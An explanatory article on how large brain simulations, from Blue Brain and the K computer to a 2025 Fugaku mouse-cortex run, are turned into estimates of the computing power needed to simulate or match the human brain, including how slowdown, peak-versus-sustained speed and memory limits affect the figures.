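# What large-scale brain simulations show about the computing power needed to match the human brain

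## How a brain simulation is turned into a FLOP/s estimate

A brain simulation is a program that calculates, in small steps of time, how a network of model nerve cells behaves. Research groups have run them on some of the world's largest supercomputers since the 2000s, mostly to study how brains work. Other people have used the computing power these simulations need as evidence about how much is needed to match the human brain. If a machine of known speed can simulate a known share of a brain, a simple calculation gives the speed needed to simulate a whole one. Choosing the inputs is harder, and estimates that people quote side by side can differ by a factor of several hundred billion.

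### Neurons and machines

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, according to a cell count that Carlsmith (2020) cites in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and these signals change the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane) open and produce a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a longer fibre, the axon, to the cell's junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the activity of the two cells. Carlsmith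 puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15, or thousands per neuron. Average firing rates are less certain. In the endnotes to Open Philanthropy's edition of the report, one neuroscientist uses 1 spike per second and another uses roughly 10.

The usual measure of computer speed in this debate is FLOP/s, floating point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations. A petascale machine performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, an exascale machine 10^18 and a zettascale machine 10^21. Manufacturers quote peak performance, the speed a machine would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait. The speed a real program reaches, called its sustained performance, is lower. Brain simulations can run far below peak because the program must look up and change entries scattered across memory for every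 spike. A program is memory-bound when the machine's capacity to store or move data limits it, so faster arithmetic would not help.

Most large simulations also run slower than the brain. Slowdown is the number of seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of activity, so a simulation running in real time has a slowdown of 1. In a typical early case, Modha's group at IBM simulated 8 million neurons, each with 6,300 synapses, on a BlueGene/L supercomputer with 4,096 processors (Modha 2007). The machine took 10 seconds to compute one second of activity, a slowdown of 10. The network had about 50 billion synapses and the machine had one terabyte of main memory, or about 20 bytes per synapse.

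### What the model contains

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of the neuron the model includes. Of the common choices, a point neuron needs the least. It is a single unit with no internal shape that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. Point-neuron models still differ in how much computation they need. The endnotes in Open Philanthropy's edition give 5 to 15 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time for the integrate-and-fire family, which does little more than keep a running sum, and about 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, whose equations follow the opening and closing of ion channels. For 86 billion neurons, that makes roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with integrate-and-fire models and 10^17 with Hodgkin-Huxley, not counting synapses.

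In a more detailed compartmental model, the modeller divides the neuron's branches into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and computes how current flows between them. In older compartmental models, the segments were typically tens of micrometres long. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that newer ones divide the cell into a three-dimensional mesh about a hundred times finer and can include chemical reactions. Even more detailed models would track proteins or, in the extreme case, every molecule.

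In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed across this whole range of detail. The report came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford on whether a computer could one day reproduce an individual brain. For each level of detail, they guessed how many things the model would have to track, how many operations each would need per time step, and how many time steps a second of brain activity would take. Multiplying the three gives the FLOP/s needed to run the simulation in real time.

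| Level of detail | Things to track | FLOP per thing per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network (point neurons) | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (compartmental neurons) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome (chemical concentrations in each compartment) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
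| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Carlsmith remarks in an endnote that the spiking row's 10^18 seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the chart, since 10^15 times 10 times 10^3 is 10^19. The electrophysiology row comes to 10^22 if one counts compartments, but to 10^23 if one counts the ten variables that Sandberg and Bostrom assign to each compartment. They use the second method for the metabolome. These tenfold discrepancies matter little in a range of 28 orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call their inputs "quite debatable". However, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a reference page by a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, repeats the 10^18 figure unchanged.

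Memory requirements grow much less than arithmetic as models become more detailed. By the same estimates, a spiking network of the whole brain would need 8,000 terabytes and a compartmental one 10,000, even though the compartmental model requires ten thousand times as much arithmetic. Simple models of very large networks are therefore especially likely to run out of memory before they run out of processing power.

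Nobody knows which row has the right level of detail for reproducing a brain. In an informal poll at the workshop, most answers fell between the spiking network (10^18 FLOP/s) and the metabolome (10^25 FLOP/s). Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early attempts might need to model protein complexes. Carlsmith adds that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended.

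### From one run to a whole brain

Sandberg and Bostrom built their figures up from guesses about components. The other route starts from a simulation that somebody has actually run, and scales it:

whole-brain FLOP/s = machine FLOP/s × slowdown × (86 billion ÷ neurons simulated)

The first two terms together give the number of operations the machine could perform in the time it took to simulate one second of brain activity. The term in brackets scales that number up from the size of the model to the size of a human brain.

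Suppose a hypothetical machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s simulates 860 million neurons, one hundredth of the number in a human brain, and takes 100 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Simulating the same neurons in real time would take a machine 100 times faster, or 10^17 FLOP/s, and simulating a whole brain would take 100 times more again, or 10^19 FLOP/s. Modha's simulation ran 10 times slower than real time, with a network smaller than a human brain's by a factor of 10,750. By the same rule, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take a machine about 100,000 times as fast as the one he used.

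The bracket assumes that computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But synapses far outnumber neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main load to scale with synapses, or with compartments in models that have them. If the invented network gave each neuron 1,000 synapses where the brain has 10,000, scaling by synapses instead of neurons would raise the answer from 10^19 to 10^20. The amount of computation can also depend on how often neurons fire. IBM's later simulator, as Open Philanthropy's endnotes describe it, updated every neuron at every time step but processed a synapse only when one of the two neurons it joined had fired. A network that fires rarely needs less computation on such a program, and Modha's 2007 network fired on average once per second.

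The estimate also assumes that the machine is fully used, because people usually enter its peak speed, the figure manufacturers publish, as "machine FLOP/s". If the invented program sustained only 5 percent of peak, the simulation itself needed 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the other 95 percent of the estimate is idle hardware. The higher number is still a fair guide to how big a machine of the same design one would have to buy, but a poor guide to how much arithmetic the model contains. Some of the arithmetic a program does perform may also be there only to make up for a lack of memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose simulation Carlsmith discusses, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store his synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the anatomy of the simulated brain at every time step.

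The estimate also depends on the model's level of detail, which does not appear in the formula. Replacing integrate-and-fire neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley ones multiplies the computation needed for each cell by about a hundred, and the whole-brain estimate rises by the same factor. The result describes the brain, and not just the program, only if the model includes everything that matters to what the brain does and little else. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was possible only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning a level below which fine detail averages out and does not affect behaviour above it. They treated the existence of such a level as an assumption that still needed testing.

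### How the figures reached AI forecasting

Forecasters became interested in these numbers because of an old way of predicting AI, associated with Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, which is to estimate the brain's computing power and then work out when computers will reach it. Open Philanthropy commissioned its report as part of a similar inquiry into when AI systems might perform the tasks that people do. In reviewing the literature, Carlsmith collected the estimates based on brain simulations, and his list is now a convenient source for them.

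In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. They extrapolated from a simulated network of 1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses, which Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* described as larger than a cat's cortex. Carlsmith found a press report from the same year in which Modha, a co-author, estimated that a computer comparable to the human brain would perform 4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 25 times lower. Carlsmith could not tell how Modha had arrived at that figure.

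In 2012, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop reported that Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project, expected to need about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain. In a 2018 video, Markram gave about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a real-time simulation of the human brain at the level of molecules. Izhikevich estimated that a real-time simulation would require about a million processors running at 384 GHz. This figure measures clock cycles rather than operations, but at one operation per cycle, the processors would together perform roughly 4 × 10^17 operations per second.

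Three of these five figures lie within a factor of three of 10^18, but they don't agree in any useful sense. The IBM estimate is for point neurons, while Markram's 2012 estimate is for a model with far more biological detail in each cell. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the more detailed model should need about ten thousand times as much computing power, so the similarity of the two estimates supports neither. Markram's two figures differ by a factor of 400 billion but don't contradict each other, because the later one is for a different model. A forecaster who uses a figure from this list therefore needs to specify which simulation it describes.

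### Two meanings of matching the brain

All of these are estimates of the computing power needed for a detailed simulation, meaning a model meant to reproduce the brain's internal biology at some chosen level, whether or not it performs any task. The most ambitious form is whole brain emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define as a model that "matches its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Such a model is judged by comparing its internal workings with a brain's.

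Functional equivalence is a different standard, which a system meets if it performs the tasks a brain performs, as well as the brain does, by whatever internal means. One of Carlsmith's examples of such a task is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares AI models of this sort to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's feathers and muscles.

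An estimate can easily start from the goal of simulating the brain's cells and end up measuring what it takes to match the brain's abilities. When the European Commission decided to put about a billion euros into a project to simulate the entire human brain, the computer scientist Ryan Adams wrote a short post, *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?* (Adams 2013), on whether a supercomputer could do it. However, he estimated the FLOP/s needed to "implement similar functionality". He got 10^15 by assuming a billion neurons, a thousand connections each, 100 spikes a second and 10 operations per spike. His neuron count is too low by a factor of 86, and correcting it alone gives about 9 × 10^16. Either figure is a guess at the computing power needed to do the brain's work, whereas Markram's exaflop was a budget for modelling its cells.

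## The exascale projections of the Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Markram's exaflop projection grew out of a model of a very small piece of rat brain. In 2005 he launched the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, which had just installed one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. His team set out to build detailed models of mammalian brains, starting with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in young rats. He later organised an international consortium to win European Union money and extend the method to a whole human brain. This much larger successor, the Human Brain Project, ran from 2013 to 2023.

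### From a rat column to an exaflop

*Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, a 2008 set of slides by Markram and Schürmann, shows how they extrapolated from the rat model to the human brain. They started with a cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre across and 1.5 millimetres tall, which they modelled with 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. Each neuron had about 350 compartments, and each compartment had about 20 ion channel models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, for a total of about 3.5 million compartments and 70 million channel models. Their Blue Gene/L had 8,192 processors, 2 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops (2.24 × 10^13 FLOP/s). With about one neuron on each processor, they estimated that the simulation ran 10 to 100 times slower than real time.

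They then scaled the column up 20,000 times to a rat brain, and the rat brain up another 1,000 times to a human one, rounding as they went:

| | Neurons | Machine speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat column | 10^4 | 10^13 | 1 terabyte | 10 to 100 |
| Rat brain | 2 × 10^8 | 10^15 | 100 terabytes | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Human brain | 10^11 | 10^18 | 100 petabytes | none on this slide |

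In the first step, the number of neurons rises 20,000-fold, but the machine gets only 100 times faster. Each processor in the rat-brain machine would have to handle about 500 neurons instead of one, so the slowdown grows 500-fold. In the second step, the number of neurons and the machine's speed grow by roughly the same factor, so the slowdown should stay about the same. An exascale machine would therefore run the human model thousands of times slower than a brain.

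### Half a day per second

Markram and Schürmann wrote on their next slide that a machine running at 10^18 FLOP/s would take half a day to compute one second of biological time. Half a day is 43,200 seconds, so the missing slowdown is a factor of 43,200, which is within the range they had given for the rat brain. Running the same model in real time would therefore take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The slide has two more lines of this kind, for faster machines, and they imply different answers:

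| Machine (FLOP/s) | Running time on the slide | Arithmetic | Implied speed for real time (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | half a day per second | 10^18 × 43,200 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 10^21 | a few seconds per second | 10^21 × a few | a few × 10^21 |
| 10^23 | one day per year | 10^23 ÷ 365 | 3 × 10^20 |

The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of about 160. A change of model can't easily explain the gap, because Markram and Schürmann meant the faster machines for more demanding work, such as simulating plasticity (lasting changes in the connections) or a brain's development. That should raise the implied figure, but it falls instead. They were probably using round numbers for a talk. The half-day line is the best supported, since it follows from the column simulation. Applying the conversion rule directly to that simulation, with 22.4 teraflops, a slowdown of 10 to 100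 and 8.6 million times as many neurons, gives 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

The half day also explains why Markram's estimate was so close to IBM's for point neurons. IBM's figure was for real-time simulation, and Markram's real-time equivalent is about 40,000 times higher, roughly the gap expected from Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Markram's real-time equivalent is also close to the 10^22 they gave for compartmental models, but this is partly coincidence, because they assumed 10^15 compartments in a human brain, while the slides imply about 3.5 × 10^13, each using over a hundred times as much machine time as they assumed.

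Markram and Schürmann pointed out that all of these figures cover only electrical activity and leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels, receptors and the ion channels that chemical signals open, the chemical messengers and reaction pathways inside cells, organelles, proteins and their interactions, and genes.

### How the slowdown dropped out

By October 2010, the exaflop figure was being quoted without the running time given in the 2008 slides. In the Human Brain Project's funding proposal of that month, the organisers promised an exascale computer, which they described as at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest machines then running. They wanted to solve the technical problems of simulating a human brain down to the level of molecules and to let scientists interact with the simulations in real time. To save computation, they planned to model highly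 active neurons in fine detail and the rest more coarsely. Even so, the plan is hard to reconcile with the 2008 slides, in which an exascale machine needs half a day to simulate one second of the brain's electrical activity alone.

Markram was more specific about the level of detail in a keynote at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2011. According to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011), he said that simulating the human brain at the cellular level would take about an exascale machine, and that this might happen by 2023 if funding and computing developed as he expected. Waldrop's *Brain in a Box*, published in Nature in February 2012, gives "roughly an exaflop" as the requirement for a model that runs from genes to behaviour and cognition. Neither article mentions the simulation running slower than real time. Carlsmith later included Waldrop's version in his list of estimates.

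Markram also made the comparison for general readers in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*. He wrote that petaflops were enough for a rat brain of 200 million neurons, but that a human brain of 89 billion would need an exascale machine, and that even this could not run a molecular simulation. The 2008 slides pair the same rat brain with the same petaflops, but also list a 5,000- to 50,000-fold slowdown. After the Human Brain Project started, Mohr's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* set out its hardware plan. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany would host a machine of about 50 petaflops in 2016–18. Full brain simulations would wait for exascale machines, which most suppliers expected around 2021–22.

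Leaving out the slowdown matters little for planning a computer centre, because a scientist may be willing to wait days for a few seconds of simulated activity. It matters much more when a forecaster takes 10^18 FLOP/s as the computing power needed to simulate a brain in real time. By the slides' own numbers, that figure is too low by a factor of 43,200, even before adding the biology they omit.

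Ignoring the slowdown also distorts the comparison with Markram's later figure of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular model. That figure is for real time, so it should be compared with the real-time figure for the electrical model, 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Going from electrical activity to molecules then multiplies the computation by about ten million, whereas the ratio between the two published numbers is 400 billion.

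### What the projects built

Blue Brain's simulations stayed far smaller than a brain. By 2008 the team had linked about 10,000 neuron models into its column, and by early 2012 it had simulated 100 connected columns on a newer Blue Gene, as Nature reported. Those columns contained about a million neurons, or one for every 86,000 in a human brain. In the same article, the neuroscientist Kevan Martin complained that the simulated tissue had no input from sense organs and produced almost no interesting behaviour. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

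The Human Brain Project ended up rather different from what Markram had proposed. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Commission, describes the project's specific objective as building a shared digital infrastructure for brain research. The project had received €607 million in EU funding by 2023, and its main product was EBRAINS, a platform of data, brain atlases, models and software. The assessment's highlights do not include a cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain. They do include The Virtual Brain, a whole-brain simulation program that researchers are testing in a clinical trial on epilepsy, but it represents brain regions by their average activity, the coarsest level on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

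Exascale computers arrived roughly when the planners expected. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LineShine in Shenzhen, China, with 22,680 nodes (separate computers that work together) and a peak of about 120 teraflops per node, or 2.7 exaflops in total. Neither of Markram's projects used such a machine to run his detailed model at human scale, so his projection was never tested directly. Later work on the simulation code allows an indirect test.

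### Counting the arithmetic

Blue Brain ran its models on NEURON, a program that neuroscientists had been developing for three decades. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, rebuilt its core because large projects were each using millions of processor-hours, and they thought it could do about ten times as much work per hour on newer machines. According to the Blue Brain Project's *CoreNEURON* (2022), a leaflet for users, the new version needs 15 to 25 percent as much memory and runs 2 to 7 times as fast. Switching to it would lower a whole-brain estimate based on a run of the old program by a factor of 2 to 7, with no change in the biology.

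Counting a model's operations avoids this problem. Schürmann, who had co-written the 2008 slides, did this by hand with Cremonesi for three published models in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (2020). They found that Blue Brain's detailed cortex model needs 8.5 × 10^9 FLOP to simulate one second of one neuron's activity, with synaptic events arriving once per second. An integrate-and-fire point neuron needs 2.3 × 10^5, about 37,000 times less. Multiplying the detailed figure by 86 billion neurons gives about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a human brain in real time.

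This count covers only the arithmetic, not idle hardware, and is towards the low end of the range that the slides imply. An exascale machine running at peak would take about 12 minutes to simulate one second. If the two versions of the model need the same amount of computation, the half day in the slides would correspond to a program that sustains a little under 2 percent of peak. The count leaves out learning and uses an average in place of the random release of chemicals at synapses.

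Such low efficiency is plausible, because the model does very little arithmetic for each piece of data it uses. Cremonesi and Schürmann calculated that simulating one detailed neuron for one second moves 31 gigabytes of data, or about four bytes for every operation. Modern machines can do many operations for each byte they move. A LineShine node, for example, can perform about 15 operations in the time its fastest memory takes to deliver one byte. If every value had to come from that memory, memory speed would limit the program to about 2 percent of the node's peak.

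Programmers can reduce the traffic by advancing each neuron several time steps while its data are in the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Even with this technique, Cremonesi and Schürmann attributed about 60 percent of the detailed model's running time to the limits of main memory. Adding processors helps only up to a point, because they must stop often to exchange spikes, and the delay in starting each exchange grows with the number of processors. Cremonesi and Schürmann concluded that fast brain-scale simulations would probably not be feasible on general-purpose supercomputers in the near future.

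Their storage estimate is close to the original projection. They count 2.9 megabytes per detailed neuron, or 250 petabytes for a human brain, compared with 100 petabytes in the slides.

### A test on the mouse cortex

In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a detailed simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the *Publication* page on the website of Neulite, their simulation program. Anton Arkhipov, a co-author at the Allen Institute in Seattle, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, with an estimated performance of 7.31 petaflops.

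Because that speed is a sustained one, the conversion rule gives an estimate of the arithmetic itself:

- 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 seconds = 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per simulated second
- 2.3 × 10^17 ÷ 9 million neurons = 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron per second
- 2.6 × 10^10 × 86 billion neurons = 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain in real time

Scaling by synapses gives 9 × 10^20 if the human brain has 10^14 synapses and 9 × 10^21 if it has 10^15. The human cortex alone would need about 5 × 10^20, based on GeekWire's count of 21 billion neurons.

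GeekWire gives Fugaku's total speed as 442 petaflops, of which the nodes in this run would account for about 400. The simulation therefore used about 1.8 percent of the available speed. If the rule uses the 400 petaflops available instead of the 7.31 used, the estimate of the machine needed for a human brain rises to about 10^23 FLOP/s.

An exascale machine with the same efficiency would take about 34 hours to simulate one second of a human brain at this level of detail. That is about three times Markram and Schürmann's estimate of half a day, which was a good estimate given that it was made 17 years earlier from a model with 10,000 neurons. One exaflop is a much less accurate estimate of what a real-time simulation needs. Running in real time would take about 2,000 times as much arithmetic per second and, at the same efficiency, a machine over 100,000 times as powerful.

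The Fugaku model is simpler than Blue Brain's in some ways, which limits what the match can show. The program's documentation, Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, lists several shortcuts. The main ion channels sit around the cell body instead of throughout the branches, and a simplified artificial axon replaces each real one. All synapses use one type of model, the software places them at random, and users can supply only a constant current as input. The estimate per neuron is still three times Cremonesi and Schürmann's count, even though such neurons should need less arithmetic than Blue Brain's. Differences in the time step or in how the team estimated its FLOP/s might explain this.

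Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model also lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. He said that running a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is ..." He thought that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. At the mouse simulation's speed per neuron, each second of the monkey's brain activity would take nearly six hours to simulate.

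## The K computer simulation of 2013 and the larger runs since

The mouse cortex simulation used most of Fugaku because each of its 9 million neurons had hundreds of compartments. The same kind of machine can simulate far larger networks of point neurons. The best-known such simulation ran in 2013 on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer in Kobe, Japan.

### A random network

According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from the Japanese institute that housed the machine, the simulated network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. It took 82,944 processors 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The team, led by Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, used NEST, a free program for simulating networks of point neurons that also runs on laptops.

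*Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the model and reports a slightly larger final run, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took 2,482 seconds to compute each simulated second. All the neurons were integrate-and-fire neurons. Four fifths were excitatory, so their spikes raised the voltage of the cells they reached, and the rest were inhibitory. Each neuron received 6,000 synapses from randomly chosen neurons. Synapses between excitatory neurons grew stronger or weaker depending on the timing of spikes on either side, a simple form of learning.

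The simulated network had none of the brain's anatomy, received only random background input and performed no task, though some press accounts described the run as a simulation of one second of human brain activity. Its average firing rate was 4.4 spikes per second, which OIST, a research institute in Okinawa that took part, called similar to the real level. The team wanted to find the limits of its software and of the machine, and RIKEN stated that the simulation was not supposed to provide new insight into the brain.

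RIKEN also said that the simulated network represented 1 percent of the brain's network. Its 1.73 billion neurons are about 2 percent of the brain's 86 billion. Its synapses are about 10 percent of the brain's total if the brain has 10^14 of them, and about 1 percent if it has 10^15. One research group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, has used both totals. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives 10^15, and *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives 10^14.

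### Two estimates from one run

The K computer had a peak speed of about 11.3 petaflops, according to Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*. Putting that into the conversion rule, with a slowdown of 2,400 and 50 times as many neurons, gives

1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,400 × 50 = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s

for a human brain in real time. This is about the same as the estimate from the detailed mouse cortex run, 2.2 × 10^21, even though a point neuron needs tens of thousands of times less arithmetic than a detailed one. The mouse estimate uses sustained speed, however, and the K estimate uses peak speed.

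Kunkel and colleagues do not give the total arithmetic in their model, but they give most of what is needed to work it out. The program updated each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, at a cost of about 10 FLOP per update, and neurons fired 4.5 times per second on average. The count below is an original estimate from those inputs, not a published figure, and it assumes that each spike arriving at a synapse costs another 10 FLOP:

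- Neuron updates: 10,000 steps × 10 FLOP = 1 × 10^5 FLOP per neuron per second
- Arriving spikes: 6,000 synapses × 4.5 spikes × 10 FLOP = 2.7 × 10^5 FLOP per neuron per second
- Whole brain: 3.7 × 10^5 FLOP × 86 billion neurons = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The result is about 40,000 times lower than the estimate from the machine's peak speed. Per neuron, it is close to the 2.3 × 10^5 FLOP that Cremonesi and Schürmann counted for a similar model. The least certain input is the number of operations per arriving spike, because the learning rule may take many more than 10. At 100 FLOP per spike, the whole-brain figure would rise to 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, still 5,000 times lower than the peak-speed estimate.

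By the lower count, the K computer did useful arithmetic at about 280 gigaflops (2.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s), roughly the peak speed of two of its 82,944 processors.

### Where the time went

As in other brain simulations, the processors spent most of their time waiting for data scattered across memory. Each spike reaches thousands of synapses, and for each synapse the program reads a strength and a delay, then adds a small number to an entry for the receiving cell. Kunkel and colleagues write that most operations are random memory accesses, and that FLOP/s is therefore of limited use for measuring these programs.

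Spreading the network over a large machine made this much worse. In the 2013 version of NEST, every processor received every spike in the network, and each of its eight cores had to check whether the spike had a target there. With 6,000 targets per neuron and about 660,000 cores, more than 99 percent of these checks found no target. The final run produced about 8.4 billion spikes per simulated second. At the speed the simulation ran, each core had on average 0.3 microseconds per spike for all its work. At peak speed, a core could have performed about 5,000 operations in that time.

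A much smaller run of the same model shows how much computing time this added. Kunkel and colleagues simulated 11,250 neurons, again with 6,000 synapses each, on a single core, taking 35.5 seconds for each second of activity. That is about 0.003 seconds of core time per neuron. The K computer needed 0.9 seconds, 280 times as much. The cores were of different types, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

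Memory also limited the size of the network. The final run filled the 1.07 petabytes available to the program, or roughly 100 bytes per synapse. A learning synapse itself took up only 24 bytes and a fixed one 16. Much of the rest went to an index, which needed a separate entry for nearly every synapse because each neuron's targets were spread so thinly. Kunkel and colleagues had already shrunk both the synapses and the index, which cut the memory requirement on the largest machines by a factor of more than three. The new version also ran the same simulation faster, which they took as a sign that memory access had been slowing the old one down.

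Random wiring is the worst case for memory and communication, because the program can't place connected neurons close together. IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009 had nearly as many neurons and synapses as the K simulation, but its wiring followed a regular modular pattern. It needed less than 0.144 petabytes of memory, about a seventh as much.

### Faster software

Jordan and colleagues changed NEST so that each processor no longer has to check every spike. Their version gives each neuron a list of the processors that hold its targets and sends its spikes only to those. They tested it on JUQUEEN, a 5.9-petaflop machine in Jülich, with a network of half a billion neurons. The old version took about 30 minutes per simulated second and the new one about 5, partly because it could also use more threads (parallel streams of instructions) on each processor. For the same model on the same machine,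 the conversion rule gives 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain with the old program and 3 × 10^20 with the new one.

Simulations of small networks have sped up far more. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review ten years of attempts to speed up one model of the cortex under a square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. By the same count as above, one second of the model's activity takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, which a single K processor could perform at peak in less than 0.2 seconds. Yet when the model appeared in 2014, simulating that second took several minutes. By 2018, NEST needed 2.5 seconds on a small cluster. A year later the model ran in real time on SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating neurons. In 2023, one consumer graphics card ran it almost four times faster than real time, and a cluster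 of 35 reprogrammable chips reached 20 times real time.

In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current speed record of 22.7 times real time, using four commercial AI chips. Each core on these chips has its own fast memory beside it, so it rarely has to wait for data. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time, even though it involves most of the arithmetic. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because the extra communication added more time than the extra processors saved.

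These results can't simply be multiplied to get figures for a whole brain. A cortical neuron gets only about half of its synapses from cells in the surrounding tissue, and the small model replaces the other half with artificial input. A brain-sized model has to simulate those connections and send their spikes between machines.

### Networks with as many neurons as a brain

The K computer's record was for what RIKEN called a "general" network. Nine months earlier, IBM had simulated more neurons than a human brain contains. In a post titled *1014* (for the number 10^14), Modha (2012) reported a run with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a supercomputer in California. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The network consisted of two billion copies of a design for a new kind of computer chip, connected in a pattern based on the monkey brain. Modha clarified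 that his team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain and had simplified the neurons and synapses to suit engineering goals.

Sequoia was built to the same design as JUQUEEN with 3.4 times as many cores, which implies a peak of about 20 petaflops. Scaling IBM's run by neurons gives 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a human brain, about 260 times lower than the K computer's figure. Most of this difference arises because IBM's simulated neurons had about 260 synapses each, while the K computer's had 6,000. Scaling both runs to 10^14 synapses instead gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s for IBM's run and 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the K computer's, which reduces the gap to a factor of 11.

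The Fudan group was the first of these teams to base a network of 86 billion neurons on images of a human brain. The preprint, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), describes 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (graphics processors). The team used scans to set how many neurons to put in each 3-millimetre block of the brain and how likely blocks were to connect. In the journal version, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) report that the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 times slower at 15 times per second and 119 times slower at 30. Roughly quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the running time, which suggests that a large part of the work did not depend on spikes.

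That is partly because the network had few synapses for them to reach. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives an average of 1,000 per neuron in the cortex and the regions beneath it, and only 100 in the brainstem and cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are. With 16 gigabytes on each GPU, the whole machine had fewer than 5 bytes of memory per synapse. This was enough because the program did not store information about individual synapses, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025).

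Golosio and colleagues are adapting NEST to GPUs, and they do store each synapse. They ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs, with 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses on each, or about 230 million neurons in total. They project that JUPITER, an exascale machine in Jülich, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. To estimate the needs of networks too large to run, they had a few GPUs build only their own share of the network. This method measures memory and construction time but not slowdown, because nothing is simulated.

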